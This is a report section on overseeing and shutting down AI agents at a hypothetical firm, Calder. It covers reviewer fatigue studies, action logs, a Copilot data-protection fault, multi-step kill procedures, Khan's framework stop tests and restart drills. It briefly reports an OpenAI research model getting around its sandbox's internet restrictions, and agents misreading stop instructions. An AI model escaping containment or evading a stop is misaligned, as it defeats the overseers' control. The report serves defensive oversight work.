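### How well people review

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Approval fatigue sets in when people get so many approval requests that they stop checking them closely. Rest may cure the fatigue, but a well-rested account manager can still trust an email too much because it is well written.

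Researchers documented automation bias long before AI agents existed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 experiment on flying by Skitka and colleagues, in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present. It also describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen asked people to decide pretrial cases with and without an algorithm's risk score. The participants anchored on the score, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

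In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI makes people worse at overseeing it. They start from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when she most needs to take over. An account manager who has approved an AI agent's offers for a year may no longer be sure what discount she would have chosen. The argument is plausible, but this is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and it describes the evidence on agents as still emerging.

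According to Mitchell and colleagues, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that experienced software developers took shortcuts when they oversaw agents. They treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

Hossain and colleagues measured how much the approval screen matters. They split 80 volunteers evenly among four screens and gave each person 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's stated restrictions.

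| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

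Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of arranging it around the consequence is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer forbidden requests with that arrangement than with the log, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 forbidden requests with each screen.

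Calder's reviewers may do worse than these volunteers, who had good reason to stay suspicious because half of the requests in the experiment were forbidden. An account manager who finds only one bad email in 50 will come to expect good ones.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as sorting an inbox and booking a ride to the airport. Eleven were part of the task, and the other seven went beyond it, for example by reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 40.3 percent of the actions that went beyond the task.

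That figure probably overstates the danger. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Many users would welcome that call, and 30 of the 34 people allowed it. Without it, the approval rate falls to 32 percent. Even so, 12 of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch.

People who miss an error often don't know it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing coding agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success in finding defects varied widely. A better display can make this problem worse. According to Hossain and colleagues, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) presents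 an interface that helped people find an agent's errors faster but also increased their false confidence.

Dhanorkar and colleagues object that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks. Reports from real use are messier but support the same conclusion. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and skipping the review when they were short of time. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 file problems in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, and in 80 of those cases someone had set the agent to approve everything automatically. The people in these reports mostly build or use software tools, and nobody seems to have run a comparable study of sales staff.

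### The case for reviewing less

A common reply is that these failures come from asking people to approve too much. People could instead decide only on the actions that matter. They could also review related actions together or leave part of the checking to software.

Yan provides some support for selective review. For 44 of the participants, an AI model screened the 18 actions beforehand. It let eight through and sent ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. This group blocked 53.9 percent of those seven and spent 120 seconds on review, compared with 59.6 percent and 142 seconds for participants who decided on every action. Screening removed almost half of the requests with a fairly small loss of protection. However, the model screened the actions only once and the whole group shared the results, so its success in catching all seven is weak evidence of how well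 it would do elsewhere.

The screening also shows that people approved 46 percent of the actions that went too far, even though the model had flagged every one of them.

Letting each user set rules in advance worked less well. Yan asked the remaining 35 participants to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. When asked, they approved 67 percent of the actions that went beyond the task, yet they felt no less in control than the other groups. Recruitment may explain some of the difference between groups, because Yan added people to this one after random assignment had ended. Still, the result is a good reason for Calder to set the levels centrally and not leave them to each account manager.

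Mitchell and colleagues recommend batching, in which an agent finishes a logical unit of work and then presents all of its changes together. This advice is based more on reasoning than on experiments. At Calder, the supervisor could look through 30 new customer notes on one screen, where a note attached to the wrong customer would stand out. Batching suits actions that she can still reverse, because an account manager who approves 30 discount offers with a single click has probably read only the first few.

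The evidence for automatic checks is better. Tracking software built by Hossain and colleagues detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations. When the software could also block actions, the share of attempts in which one agent did something forbidden fell from 43.3 to 5.0 percent, with little effect on legitimate work. Fatigue doesn't affect software, so Calder should let it enforce any rule it can check exactly, such as the 20 percent limit on discounts.

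Automated checking is less reliable when a model has to interpret what an action means. Yan tested a model that sorted software tools by their consequences, and a "never" rule based on its labels failed to stop 14 percent of the tools it should have covered. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn in the *Singapore Consensus*, an international statement of research priorities, that as developers use AI to oversee other AI, people may struggle to check that oversight.

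Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are necessary but doubt they are enough. A reviewer still needs time, relevant skills and no personal interest in approving. They also suggest having people record their own view before they see the system's proposal. For a large campaign, the finance analyst could write down the discount she would offer before opening the agent's proposal. In earlier experiments, Buçinca and colleagues found that such techniques can reduce overreliance, although users may dislike them. Calder should save this step for actions that need two approvals, where a few extra minutes are easy to justify.

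### Five hours or thirty minutes

Suppose the agent takes 400 actions a day that are worth checking, and each check takes 45 seconds. Reviewing them all would take five hours a day, while reviewing a random tenth would take 30 minutes.

The assumed 45 seconds is a little longer than the median times Hossain and colleagues measured. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per decision. At that pace, someone could review all 400 actions in under an hour, but those participants approved 40 percent of what they should have questioned.

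If 2 percent of the actions are wrong, the agent makes eight errors a day. A random tenth of the actions will include 0.8 of those errors on average, so the supervisor will miss about seven. On 43 percent of days the sample will contain no errors, and the supervisor could easily conclude that the agent is working perfectly.

Sampling is better at revealing a general problem with the agent. If the 2 percent error rate continues for a working week, the chance that all five daily samples are free of errors is only about 1 percent. But sampling is almost useless for catching a rare, serious mistake. If the agent makes one disastrous offer in a day, a random 10 percent sample has a 90 percent chance of missing it.

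The levels let Calder focus on the actions where mistakes would be serious. Suppose that 340 of the 400 actions are of the kind that staff review afterward, 55 need one approval and five need two. Calder checks all 60 that need approval and a tenth of the rest.

| Plan | Checks a day | Time | Errors that nobody checks, out of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 400 | 5 hours | None |
| A random tenth | 40 | 30 minutes | About 7, some possibly serious |
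| Every approval and a tenth of the rest | 99 | 74 minutes | About 6, all minor |

A person can review every action that could cost Calder real money by spending 44 minutes more than it would take to check a random tenth of actions. If the number of approvals grows, the company should slow the agent down before it reduces the time spent on each check.

Reviewers can miss errors in the actions they check. If Calder's staff did as well as the volunteers who used the best approval screen, they would still miss about two of the eight errors when reviewing all 400 actions. If they saw only a short description of each action, they would miss more than four. A better approval screen could therefore help Calder more than extra hours of review.

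### What the logs record and who may read them

Calder depends on logs to check actions that don't wait for a person's approval, but the logs that come with the dashboard products contain only some of the information it needs. For example, Microsoft's audit log and usage records don't show whether an email quoted the right price.

Tableau Cloud's audit trail for AI works only after an administrator turns it on in Salesforce. The records go to Data Cloud, Salesforce's data store, where they may use up paid credits. Tableau warns that the audit data can take a few hours to become available. Free trial sites have no audit trail in Data Cloud, so a company can't test the logs during a free trial.

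Calder should measure the log delay in each product by asking the assistant a distinctive question and timing how long the question takes to appear in the log. If the log is three hours late, an agent that takes 400 actions in an eight-hour day takes 150 of them before the supervisor can see the first. The supervisor can use that log to review finished work but not to catch a fault in progress. To catch one, Calder needs live counters in the software that carries out the agent's actions, such as the number of emails sent in the past ten minutes.

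The same software should keep an action log, with an entry for everything the agent does or tries to do. Sure lists what such an entry needs, and Calder could reduce the list to six items:

1. the action that the agent attempted, with its exact details
2. the person or account whose authority it used
3. the data behind it
4. the rule that applied, and whether the software allowed, held or refused the action
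5. who approved it, and what that person saw on the screen
6. the version of the model and the time

Companies often don't record what the approver saw. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, Phiri's contribution to a discussion on a European Commission forum, points out that many organizations can prove that someone overrode a system but not what that person was looking at. Another participant, Royce Priem, adds that nobody can reconstruct this later unless the software captured the screen and the state of the action at the moment of decision. These are forum opinions, not the Commission's position, but the point is hard to dispute. If an account manager approved a wrong price, Calder needs to know whether the request showed her that price.

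The supervisor should also compare the agent's own summaries with the action log from time to time. If the agent reports 40 delivery confirmations and the log contains 37, someone needs to find out why.

A log that shows how well people review the assistant's actions also records how they work. Mitchell and colleagues call this a form of workplace surveillance and warn that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. Staff also type things into a chat box that they would not say to a manager. In Germany, Calder would very probably need the works council's agreement to keep such a log.

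Calder can reduce the intrusion by restricting who sees what. The supervisor sees the agent's actions and the approvals for them. The tenant administrator can look up an employee's questions only to investigate a specific fault, and the log records each lookup. The compliance officer sees review times and approval rates for each team. He can ask for an individual's figures if something has gone wrong, but nobody may use them in appraisals or pay decisions.

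Targets would cause a different problem. If Calder required at least 45 seconds for every review, some people would open the request, wait and click Yes.

### The fault that let Copilot summarize confidential emails

In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat summarized some emails labeled "Confidential", even though administrators had set rules to block it from using them. Customers noticed the failure before Microsoft acknowledged it. The rules were part of data loss prevention, a group of controls meant to stop software from using or sharing material that a company has marked as sensitive.

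Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes a service advisory in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labeled items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared unaffected. Microsoft confirmed the fault in a statement to ITPro for *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*.

Customers first reported the problem on January 21. Microsoft's advisory is dated February 3, and by February 10 the company was rolling out a fix, which it expected to complete by February 24. The fault therefore lasted at least 13 days, and at least 20 for any customer still waiting on February 10. It could have begun as early as June 2025, when Microsoft released the control for emails as a preview (Microsoft, 2025), although some reports, including Knutsson's *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters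 for data security*, treat the date of the first complaint as the start. Microsoft did not disclose how many organizations the fault affected.

The label on the emails and the rule requiring Copilot to follow it, both customer controls, failed to keep the emails from Copilot. Ordinary access permissions still worked. Microsoft said that nobody saw anything they were not already authorized to see, because Copilot drew on emails that the user had written. A notice about the fault appeared on an IT support dashboard of England's National Health Service (NHS). The NHS said that no patient data had been exposed, according to a BBC report cited in *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users* (Shrivastava, 2026).

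So the direct harm was probably small. For anyone overseeing an assistant, it matters more that the failure was so hard to see. The administrator's portal would still have shown the rule as active. The specialist who wrote the Office365ITPros article learned only from a reader's comment that his own organization was affected. Microsoft had warned in its notice of the preview that the preview had no alerts or audit records, and if these were still missing in January, customers had no logs to check.

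A simple test would have exposed the fault. After the fix, Office365ITPros sent a labeled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. In January, the same test on a sent email would probably have produced a summary.

Calder also uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, so the tenant administrator should put a labeled test item in every kind of place where staff keep confidential material, including sent mail and drafts, and ask Copilot about each one every week. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, recommends also asking about each item before the rule takes effect, because a later refusal might otherwise only mean that Copilot never found the item.

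Microsoft has since announced a standard message to tell users when a company policy has kept some content from Copilot. The message makes the test easier to interpret, but an ordinary user won't notice a failure unless she knows the message should have appeared.

### Warning signs and what to do about them

Calder's triggers for stopping the agent, such as two matching complaints, belong in a longer list of warning signs with a response for each.

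Some warning signs concern the reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, reviewers who disagree with the agent less often, and reviewers who no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise. All of these signs are ambiguous. If an account manager used to reject one in 10 of the agent's emails and now rejects one in 50, the manager may have stopped reading them, or the agent may have improved.

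Planted errors can help tell the difference. Airports test baggage screeners by adding images of fake threats to their X-rays, and Calder could occasionally put an email with a wrong price in the approval queue. The software must block that email from being sent, whatever the account manager decides. Staff should know that the company plants errors, but not when.

Missing one planted error is weak evidence of a problem, since volunteers with the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved about a quarter of the forbidden requests. If an attentive reviewer misses one planted error in four, she will miss two in a row only about 6 percent of the time. After two misses, a colleague should take over for a while and recheck her recent approvals. Calder should treat this as a sign of fatigue or a poor screen, not misconduct.

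| Warning sign | Response | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| One email has a wrong name or price | Override: correct or reject it | Account manager |
| One customer note is wrong | Override: correct it and check the other notes from that day | Sales supervisor |
| Two customers make the same complaint | Pause all unsent emails | Any dashboard user |
| The agent drafts a discount above 20 percent | Pause all unsent emails | Software, which alerts the supervisor |
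| A reviewer approves two planted errors in a row | Pause the emails she has approved but the agent has not yet sent | Sales supervisor |
| Record changes exceed the limit per minute | Stop record edits | Software, which alerts the supervisor and the on-call engineer |
| The agent attempts a forbidden action | Stop the agent | Software, which alerts the tenant administrator |
| The agent has acted, but the action log has no entry | Stop the agent | Tenant administrator |
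| Copilot reveals a labeled test item | Stop Copilot for everyone who handles such material | Tenant administrator, who also reports it to Microsoft |

A missing log entry justifies stopping the agent even if the action was harmless, because without a complete log Calder can't tell what else the agent has done.

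## Stopping the assistant completely and testing the stop

Suppose the tenant administrator discovers that the email agent has written to a customer and the action log has no entry for it. Under Calder's rules she must stop the agent, so she turns it off. By then the agent may have given the mail service 50 emails to send at 2 p.m. and asked another agent to check stock levels. It may also hold an access token that works for another hour. Turning off the agent may not cancel the emails or the stock check, or revoke the token.

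*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how a stop can fail. An operator cancels a task and receives confirmation, revokes the token that started it, and sees that the program has exited. All three signs of success are accurate, but none of them covers a queue on another system that has already accepted a message from the task, and a worker there can still carry it out.

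A complete stop therefore takes several steps. Blocking new requests comes first because otherwise the agent could restart work that someone has just cancelled.

| Step | What Calder does | What it leaves running or unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Block new requests | Hold unsent emails and turn off whatever starts the agent | Tasks already under way |
| 2. Cancel running work | Cancel open tasks and clear the queues | Actions that other systems have accepted |
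| 3. Revoke tokens and credentials | Disable the agent's identity, then revoke the tokens it holds | Work that no longer needs those tokens; other agents with their own |
| 4. Stop agents it started | Cancel the tasks it gave them | Any agent missing from Calder's records |
| 5. Cut network access, if needed | Make the mail service and customer database refuse its connections | Jobs already inside those systems |
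| 6. Preserve logs | Copy them to a place where nobody can edit them | Wrong offers that customers can still accept |
| 7. Check what already happened | Compare the log with the mail service and the database | Wrong records that staff are still using |
| 8. Repair it | Correct the records and write to the customers | Effects outside the software, such as a delivery to the wrong address |

### Cancelling work and revoking access

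Cancelling a task often means only asking another system to stop it. Zhu and Wang point out that MCP and A2A, two standards for connecting agents, work this way. This is reasonable, since a remote system may already have passed the point where it can stop. But a reply of "cancelled" may show only that the other system accepted the request, so the administrator has to check that the tasks themselves have stopped, including any workflows the agent started in Power Automate.

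Revoking access also takes more than one action. Okta sells software that controls which people and programs can sign in to a company's systems. According to Okta's support page, as it stood in June 2026, an administrator who wants to stop an agent must disable three things by hand:

1. the agent's record
2. the application linked to it
3. the authorization server, which issues its tokens

After the three steps, the agent can't obtain new tokens, but it can keep working with any it already has until they expire, unless the administrator revokes them separately.

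In a product announcement, Okta promises that the company can "instantly revoke all access tokens". Okta's datasheet calls manual deactivation an instant kill switch only for new token requests and future authorizations, which matches the support page. A customer can check which description is right by keeping a test token, carrying out the procedure and trying the token again.

Existing tokens can keep working because many systems check only that a token is genuine and hasn't expired. They don't check with the issuer whether it has been revoked, so even explicit revocation may take effect late or not at all. Calder should test each system the agent can reach.

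Disabling the email agent's authorization server would probably also cut off any other programs that get their tokens from it, so the agent should have its own server as well as its own identity. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Shanti Greene of the AI company AnswerRocket similarly recommends giving each agent its own key for outside services, so that staff can revoke it on the provider's platform without disturbing anything else.

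### Stopping other agents and cutting the network

Suppose the email agent has started a second agent to translate offers into German. If the translator has its own token, revoking the email agent's tokens won't stop it. Tsipursky recommends in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* that any delegated task inherit the limits of the agent that created it. At Calder, the translator's token would then expire no later than the email agent's. The action log should also record which agent started which, so that the administrator knows what else to stop.

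The stock planner's data agent needs different treatment because staff use it too. Turning it off would interrupt them, but leaving it on might let it finish a request from the faulty agent. Zhu and Wang propose ending only the work that depends on the faulty agent's authority and letting the rest continue under someone else's authority. Their proposed software collects evidence from every system involved and reports whether any work that depends on the faulty agent's authority can still have an effect. If evidence is missing, the software reports "indeterminate", however long the operator waits.

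All 17 test scenarios produced the expected result, but none used a real outside service. A commercial mail provider might not supply the evidence the method needs.

If something is still acting after these steps, or nobody can tell whether it is, the administrator should cut the agent's network access. On August 20, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents with significant autonomy. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* quotes its recommendation that organizations always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. The NCSC says this may require stopping the program and restricting the agent's network access and its connection to the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC is still preparing formal guidance to replace this advice.

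Calder's agent would run on Microsoft's servers, so Calder cannot shut it down directly. It can only block the agent's access to the mail service and the customer database. The security company CrowdStrike introduced a product in November 2026 that terminates an agent where it runs, prevents it from restarting and cuts off its access to the company network. Such a product may suit agents on a company's own laptops and servers, but it would probably do little to stop one running in a vendor's cloud.

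Cutting the network is the fifth step because it can leave a record half changed. But if the agent is deleting customer records, the administrator should cut the network first and deal with any half-changed record later.

### Preserving the evidence and repairing the damage

Deleting a faulty agent could destroy the instructions and settings that explain the fault. Guy Bourgault of the technology company Concentrix told IT Brew that companies retiring an agent should deactivate it and archive its prompts, reference material and limits. The same precaution makes sense after a fault. Calder can't keep a copy of Microsoft's model, so it should record which version it used and save everything it does control.

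The tenant administrator stopped this agent because its log was incomplete, so she can't rely on that log alone to find out what it did. She has to start with the systems it acted on and mark each email and record change as completed, stopped in time, or unknown. The 50 emails scheduled for 2 p.m. stay marked as unknown until the mail service confirms that it has cancelled them.

Repairs should start with mistakes that are still getting more expensive, such as a wrong discount that customers can accept until Friday. Restoring old versions of customer records needs care because it can undo later corrections. If the agent changed a plumber's address and an account manager then corrected his phone number, restoring the whole record would bring back the wrong number.

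### Why typing "stop" is not enough

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* explains that an agent consists of a model and the software that connects it to its tools. Typing "stop" into the chat is quick and may work, but the instruction reaches only the model, and the tools keep working whether or not the model follows it. Even if the model stops, it can't recall emails that the mail service has already accepted.

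Agents can also interpret instructions in literal or unexpected ways, according to the NCSC. An agent told to stop sending an offer might start sending the next one instead. During long tasks, the software may also lose an instruction when it condenses earlier parts of the conversation to fit the model's limits. The NCSC therefore advises organizations to combine prompts with technical controls.

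An account manager can still type "stop", but she should press the pause button first.

### Khan's tests of six agent frameworks

A stop button built into the agent's software should be more dependable than a typed instruction. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested this on six open-source frameworks, which are ready-made software for building agents: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

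Khan started from four guarantees that a person would reasonably expect from a stop. For each one, he wrote small programs that differed only in the control under test, and decided beforehand what would count as a violation. The programs used no language model, so any failure came from the framework. They recorded each action at the moment the software could no longer take it back.

| Promise | Result |
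|---|---|
| While the agent waits for approval, no action covered by the pause happens | An action in the same step as the approval request happened during the pause in all five frameworks that ask for approval beforehand |
| A rejected action never happens | The rejection came too late in the same five |
| When the agent resumes, it doesn't repeat an action | An action taken before the pause happened twice in LangGraph and LangGraph.js, but not in the other three frameworks tested |
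| Once the user sees that the agent has stopped, nothing more happens | An action could still finish after a cancellation in all six, and after a reported timeout in three |

CrewAI is missing from the first two results because it asks for a person's feedback only after the action.

The approval failure occurs because agents can do several things at once. Suppose Calder's agent asks an account manager to approve a discount and, in the same step, sends the email offering it. The approval request pauses only its own branch of the work, so the email goes out while the manager is still reading the request. A quicker answer would not have prevented this.

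Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled for the same step as an approval request happened during the pause. None of the 363 actions placed after the approval or the 331 parallel actions scheduled for a later step did. Developers can therefore avoid this failure by making the action depend on the approval.

He then connected four language models to LangGraph and gave each one 300 runs. Actions happened during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs, or 18 percent. The rate varied greatly by model:

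- GPT-4o: 133 of 300
- Llama 3.3 70B: 56 of 300
- Claude Sonnet 4.6: 26 of 300
- DeepSeek's chat model: none

The models differed in how often they requested the risky combination of actions. Whenever one did, the action happened before anyone could decide whether to allow it. GPT-4o gave similar results in two other frameworks, with 121 failures in 300 runs on LlamaIndex Workflows and 143 in 300 on LangGraph.js.

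Khan's 18 percent figure comes from three tasks he chose that tended to produce the risky combination, in a test workflow that put the approval and the action side by side, so it doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. On a separate benchmark of retail and airline tasks, two models mostly looked up information first and then acted one step at a time. None of the 71 batches of tool requests that needed approval also included a harmless lookup, which is the combination he had counted in his own tasks.

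But some jobs naturally involve two actions. Khan gave GPT-4o five such jobs, such as publishing something and announcing it, and it requested both actions together in all 500 runs. Calder's agent would often do jobs like these, for example changing a delivery address and emailing the customer to confirm it.

Khan also searched for public reports of similar failures and found 13. Eight described repeated actions or cancellations that didn't work. The other five concerned faults in how LangGraph handles several approval requests at once, and none described an action that happened while someone was deciding. People may not notice when this happens, since a person who clicks "reject" has little reason to check whether the email has already gone.

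These may not all be defects. Khan acknowledges that the frameworks imply the four promises without formally making them, and some developers may have chosen this behaviour for speed. The behaviour would mislead an account manager in either case.

The study doesn't cover closed services such as Microsoft's operations agent, because Khan couldn't examine their software. Calder would therefore have to test its planned agent to find out whether it has these faults.

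### A gate outside the agent

Khan's remedy is a separate program, SoundGate, that stands between the agent and everything it can change. Before the agent's software sends an email or edits a record, it must ask the gate for permission. Each request includes the run (one job that someone can cancel as a whole) and a fixed name for the action, such as "offer 118 to Marsh Plumbing". The gate then checks, in this order:

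1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If someone has rejected it, refuse.
4. If it needs approval, hold it until someone decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The agent's own software can still run steps in the wrong order, but the email stays at the gate until someone approves it. When Khan sent the actions from the same 1,200 runs through SoundGate, none happened during the pause. In a benchmark, the gate added about a millisecond to each change and blocked no legitimate changes.

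All of this depends on every action going through the gate. If a developer connects a new tool and forgets to route it through the gate, that tool's actions will happen unchecked and nobody will get a warning. Khan's solution is to let the tools connect only to the gate, so a forgotten tool fails with an error the first time someone uses it. Network rules don't cover tools that act through shared files or other programs on the same computer, so those tools need their own restrictions.

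The software should also keep an action's name the same each time it retries, because the gate can't detect a duplicate that has a new name. The gate can't call back an action it has released, so Calder should hold an email scheduled for 2 p.m. at the gate until 2 p.m., rather than pass it to the mail service in the morning.

Calder already needs software to carry out, count and log the agent's actions. That software is the natural place for a gate, and the pause button should work there too.

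OpenAI built a kill switch for its research models. In September 2026, one of these models got around the internet restrictions in its test environment. The monitoring system detected this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone shut it down manually about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

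OpenAI's *Control Room*, announced in November, can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that the software running the model checks whether each job still has permission before it generates anything. The job's own code cannot affect this check, and if Control Room fails, every request is refused. But Control Room stops only the model's output, so a command that has already reached another system could presumably still take effect. Khan's gate covers actions, which matter more to Calder.

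### Ninety minutes and 180 emails

Suppose a fault makes the email agent send two wrong offers a minute, more than twice its normal pace. An account manager takes 10 minutes to notice and another 15 to reach someone with the authority to stop it. The administrator needs five minutes to disable the agent's identity. The agent may have obtained a new one-hour token just before that, so it can continue for up to 60 minutes more. It could therefore send 180 wrong emails in 90 minutes, which would cost Calder $45,000 at $250 each.

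The table shows what each change would save if Calder made only that one.

| Change | Minutes until the last email | Emails sent | Emails avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 180 | 0 |
| Disable the identity in one minute instead of five | 86 | 172 | 8 |
| Notice in one minute, with an automatic alert | 81 | 162 | 18 |
| Let the person who notices disable the identity | 75 | 150 | 30 |
| Limit the agent to one email a minute | 90 | 90 | 90 |
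| Use tokens that expire after 10 minutes | 40 | 80 | 100 |
| Revoke existing tokens at once | 30 | 60 | 120 |
| Let the person who notices pause the agent at a gate | 10 | 20 | 160 |

Pausing at the gate saves the most time because nobody has to find someone with authority, disable the identity or wait for the token to expire. If a company has no gate, revoking existing tokens saves the most time, provided the mail service checks for revoked tokens. If it doesn't, short-lived tokens are nearly as good and need no action during the emergency. The NCSC also recommends giving credentials the shortest practical lifetime.

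Training the administrator to work faster would help very little while old tokens still work. Once that is fixed, half of the remaining delay is the 15 minutes it takes to find someone with authority.

The 60 minutes is the worst case. If the administrator disables the identity at a random point in the token's life, the token has 30 minutes left on average. An agent with separate tokens for three systems, obtained at unrelated times, takes longer to stop because the last token expires after an average of 45 minutes.

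With a gate, the only delay left is the time it takes to notice a problem. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga makes this point about CrowdStrike's product in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, arguing that stopping an agent is easier than knowing which one to stop in time and proving afterward what it did. In the table, an automatic alert prevents only 18 emails, but if it also paused the agent at the gate, the total would fall from 20 emails to two.

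### Running a drill

Companies seem more confident that they can stop agents than their controls justify. In the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey, only 11 percent of respondents said they automatically block an agent that acts outside its job, according to PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents*. Another 38 percent wait for a person to approve the action, and 24 percent only log it. Khan's results are a reason to test whether the action waits for that approval.

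IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports on a survey by WanAware, which sells monitoring software. Nine in ten IT leaders thought they could find and remove rogue agents, but only 26 percent thought they could measure the agents' impact within minutes. Like the Alliance's survey, this one recorded what people said about their companies without testing it.

A drill provides better evidence. Tsipursky suggests asking a test agent to make several harmless changes and withdrawing its permission halfway through, while some changes are still queued. Someone then checks independently that the queued and delegated work stopped, because a green light on a dashboard doesn't prove it did.

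For Calder's drill, a copy of the agent sends offers to mailboxes the company owns, and one offer has an obviously wrong price. The account managers on duty know that drills happen but not when. The agent also has emails scheduled for later, an open approval request and a task it has given the translator.

| What to check | How to check it | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the first wrong email to the pause | Mail service's clock | 10 minutes or less |
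| Emails after the pause | Look in the receiving mailboxes | None, including after the last scheduled time |
| Existing tokens | Try them on each system | Every system refuses them within five minutes of the stop order |
| The translator's task | Look in the system where it works | No changes after the stop order |
| The open approval request | Click Yes after the stop | Nothing happens |
| What the agent did | Compare the action log with the other systems | A complete list within an hour |

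The 10-minute limit is based on how much Calder is prepared to lose. If it can accept $5,000 in wrong offers, the assistant can send 20 emails before it must be stopped, which takes 10 minutes at two a minute. Under Zhu and Wang's rule, a test counts as a failure if nobody can determine its result.

Passing one drill is weak evidence that the stop works reliably. If the technical part of the stop fails one time in ten, it will still pass a single drill 90 percent of the time, but its chance of passing 30 in a row is about 4 percent. Calder should therefore automate this part and run it 30 times before launch, varying when the stop is triggered. It should repeat those runs after every change to the agent's tools, permissions or software, since Khan's results apply only to the versions he tested.

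The human part of the test takes more staff time, so running it once a quarter is reasonable, with one drill a year at night or on a weekend. In a list of readiness questions, SANS, a cybersecurity training organization, asks whether anyone would get an alert within an hour on a Saturday. It also asks how long replacing every credential would take and when the company last did so "for real rather than on paper".

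### Conditions for restarting

Calder's authority table requires someone to fix the fault and test the fix before two people approve a restart. Those two people also need to know that the controls still work. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance from three US agencies, written mainly for companies that train and test highly capable agents. It makes checking and strengthening the controls a separate stage before an agent resumes. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists what to check, including monitoring, logging, limits on outgoing connections and the shutdown mechanism itself. The agencies also want senior leaders to be satisfied with the remaining risk. At Calder, the tenant administrator and the compliance officer make that judgment.

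Before they approve a restart, the two should confirm that:

- the agent has new credentials and every system refuses the old ones
- someone has deleted or reapproved each email that was waiting when the agent stopped
- Calder knows which actions the agent completed, so that it won't repeat them
- the automated stop test passes again

The agent should also start a new run instead of resuming the old one. In LangGraph, a resumed run repeated actions from before the pause, so a customer could receive the same offer twice.

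The restart can be gradual. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model behaved in ways that its tests had not caught. OpenAI turned those failures into new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action and gave users more control. It then restored only limited access.

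On the first day, Calder could let its agent draft emails without sending them, then let it send 20 a day while the supervisor reads each one. The NCSC suggests running autonomous agents during office hours at first and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. Before the first email goes out, the two approvers should write down what would make them stop the agent again, such as one more wrong price in the first week.

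## Preparing for a shutdown decided outside the organization

Calder's two approvers can restart the email agent only if the model behind it is still available, which other organizations decide. A software vendor sells the assistant, a cloud host runs the model, a model supplier develops the model, and governments can give orders to all three. For Power BI, Microsoft is both vendor and host, and OpenAI supplies the model.

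| Who | What they can switch off | Notice the customer can expect | What the customer can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | The assistant or one of its features | Often weeks for a planned change, none in an emergency | Many new features, but not a removal |
| Cloud host | Access to the model on its servers | Depends on the contract | Nothing, unless it has another host |
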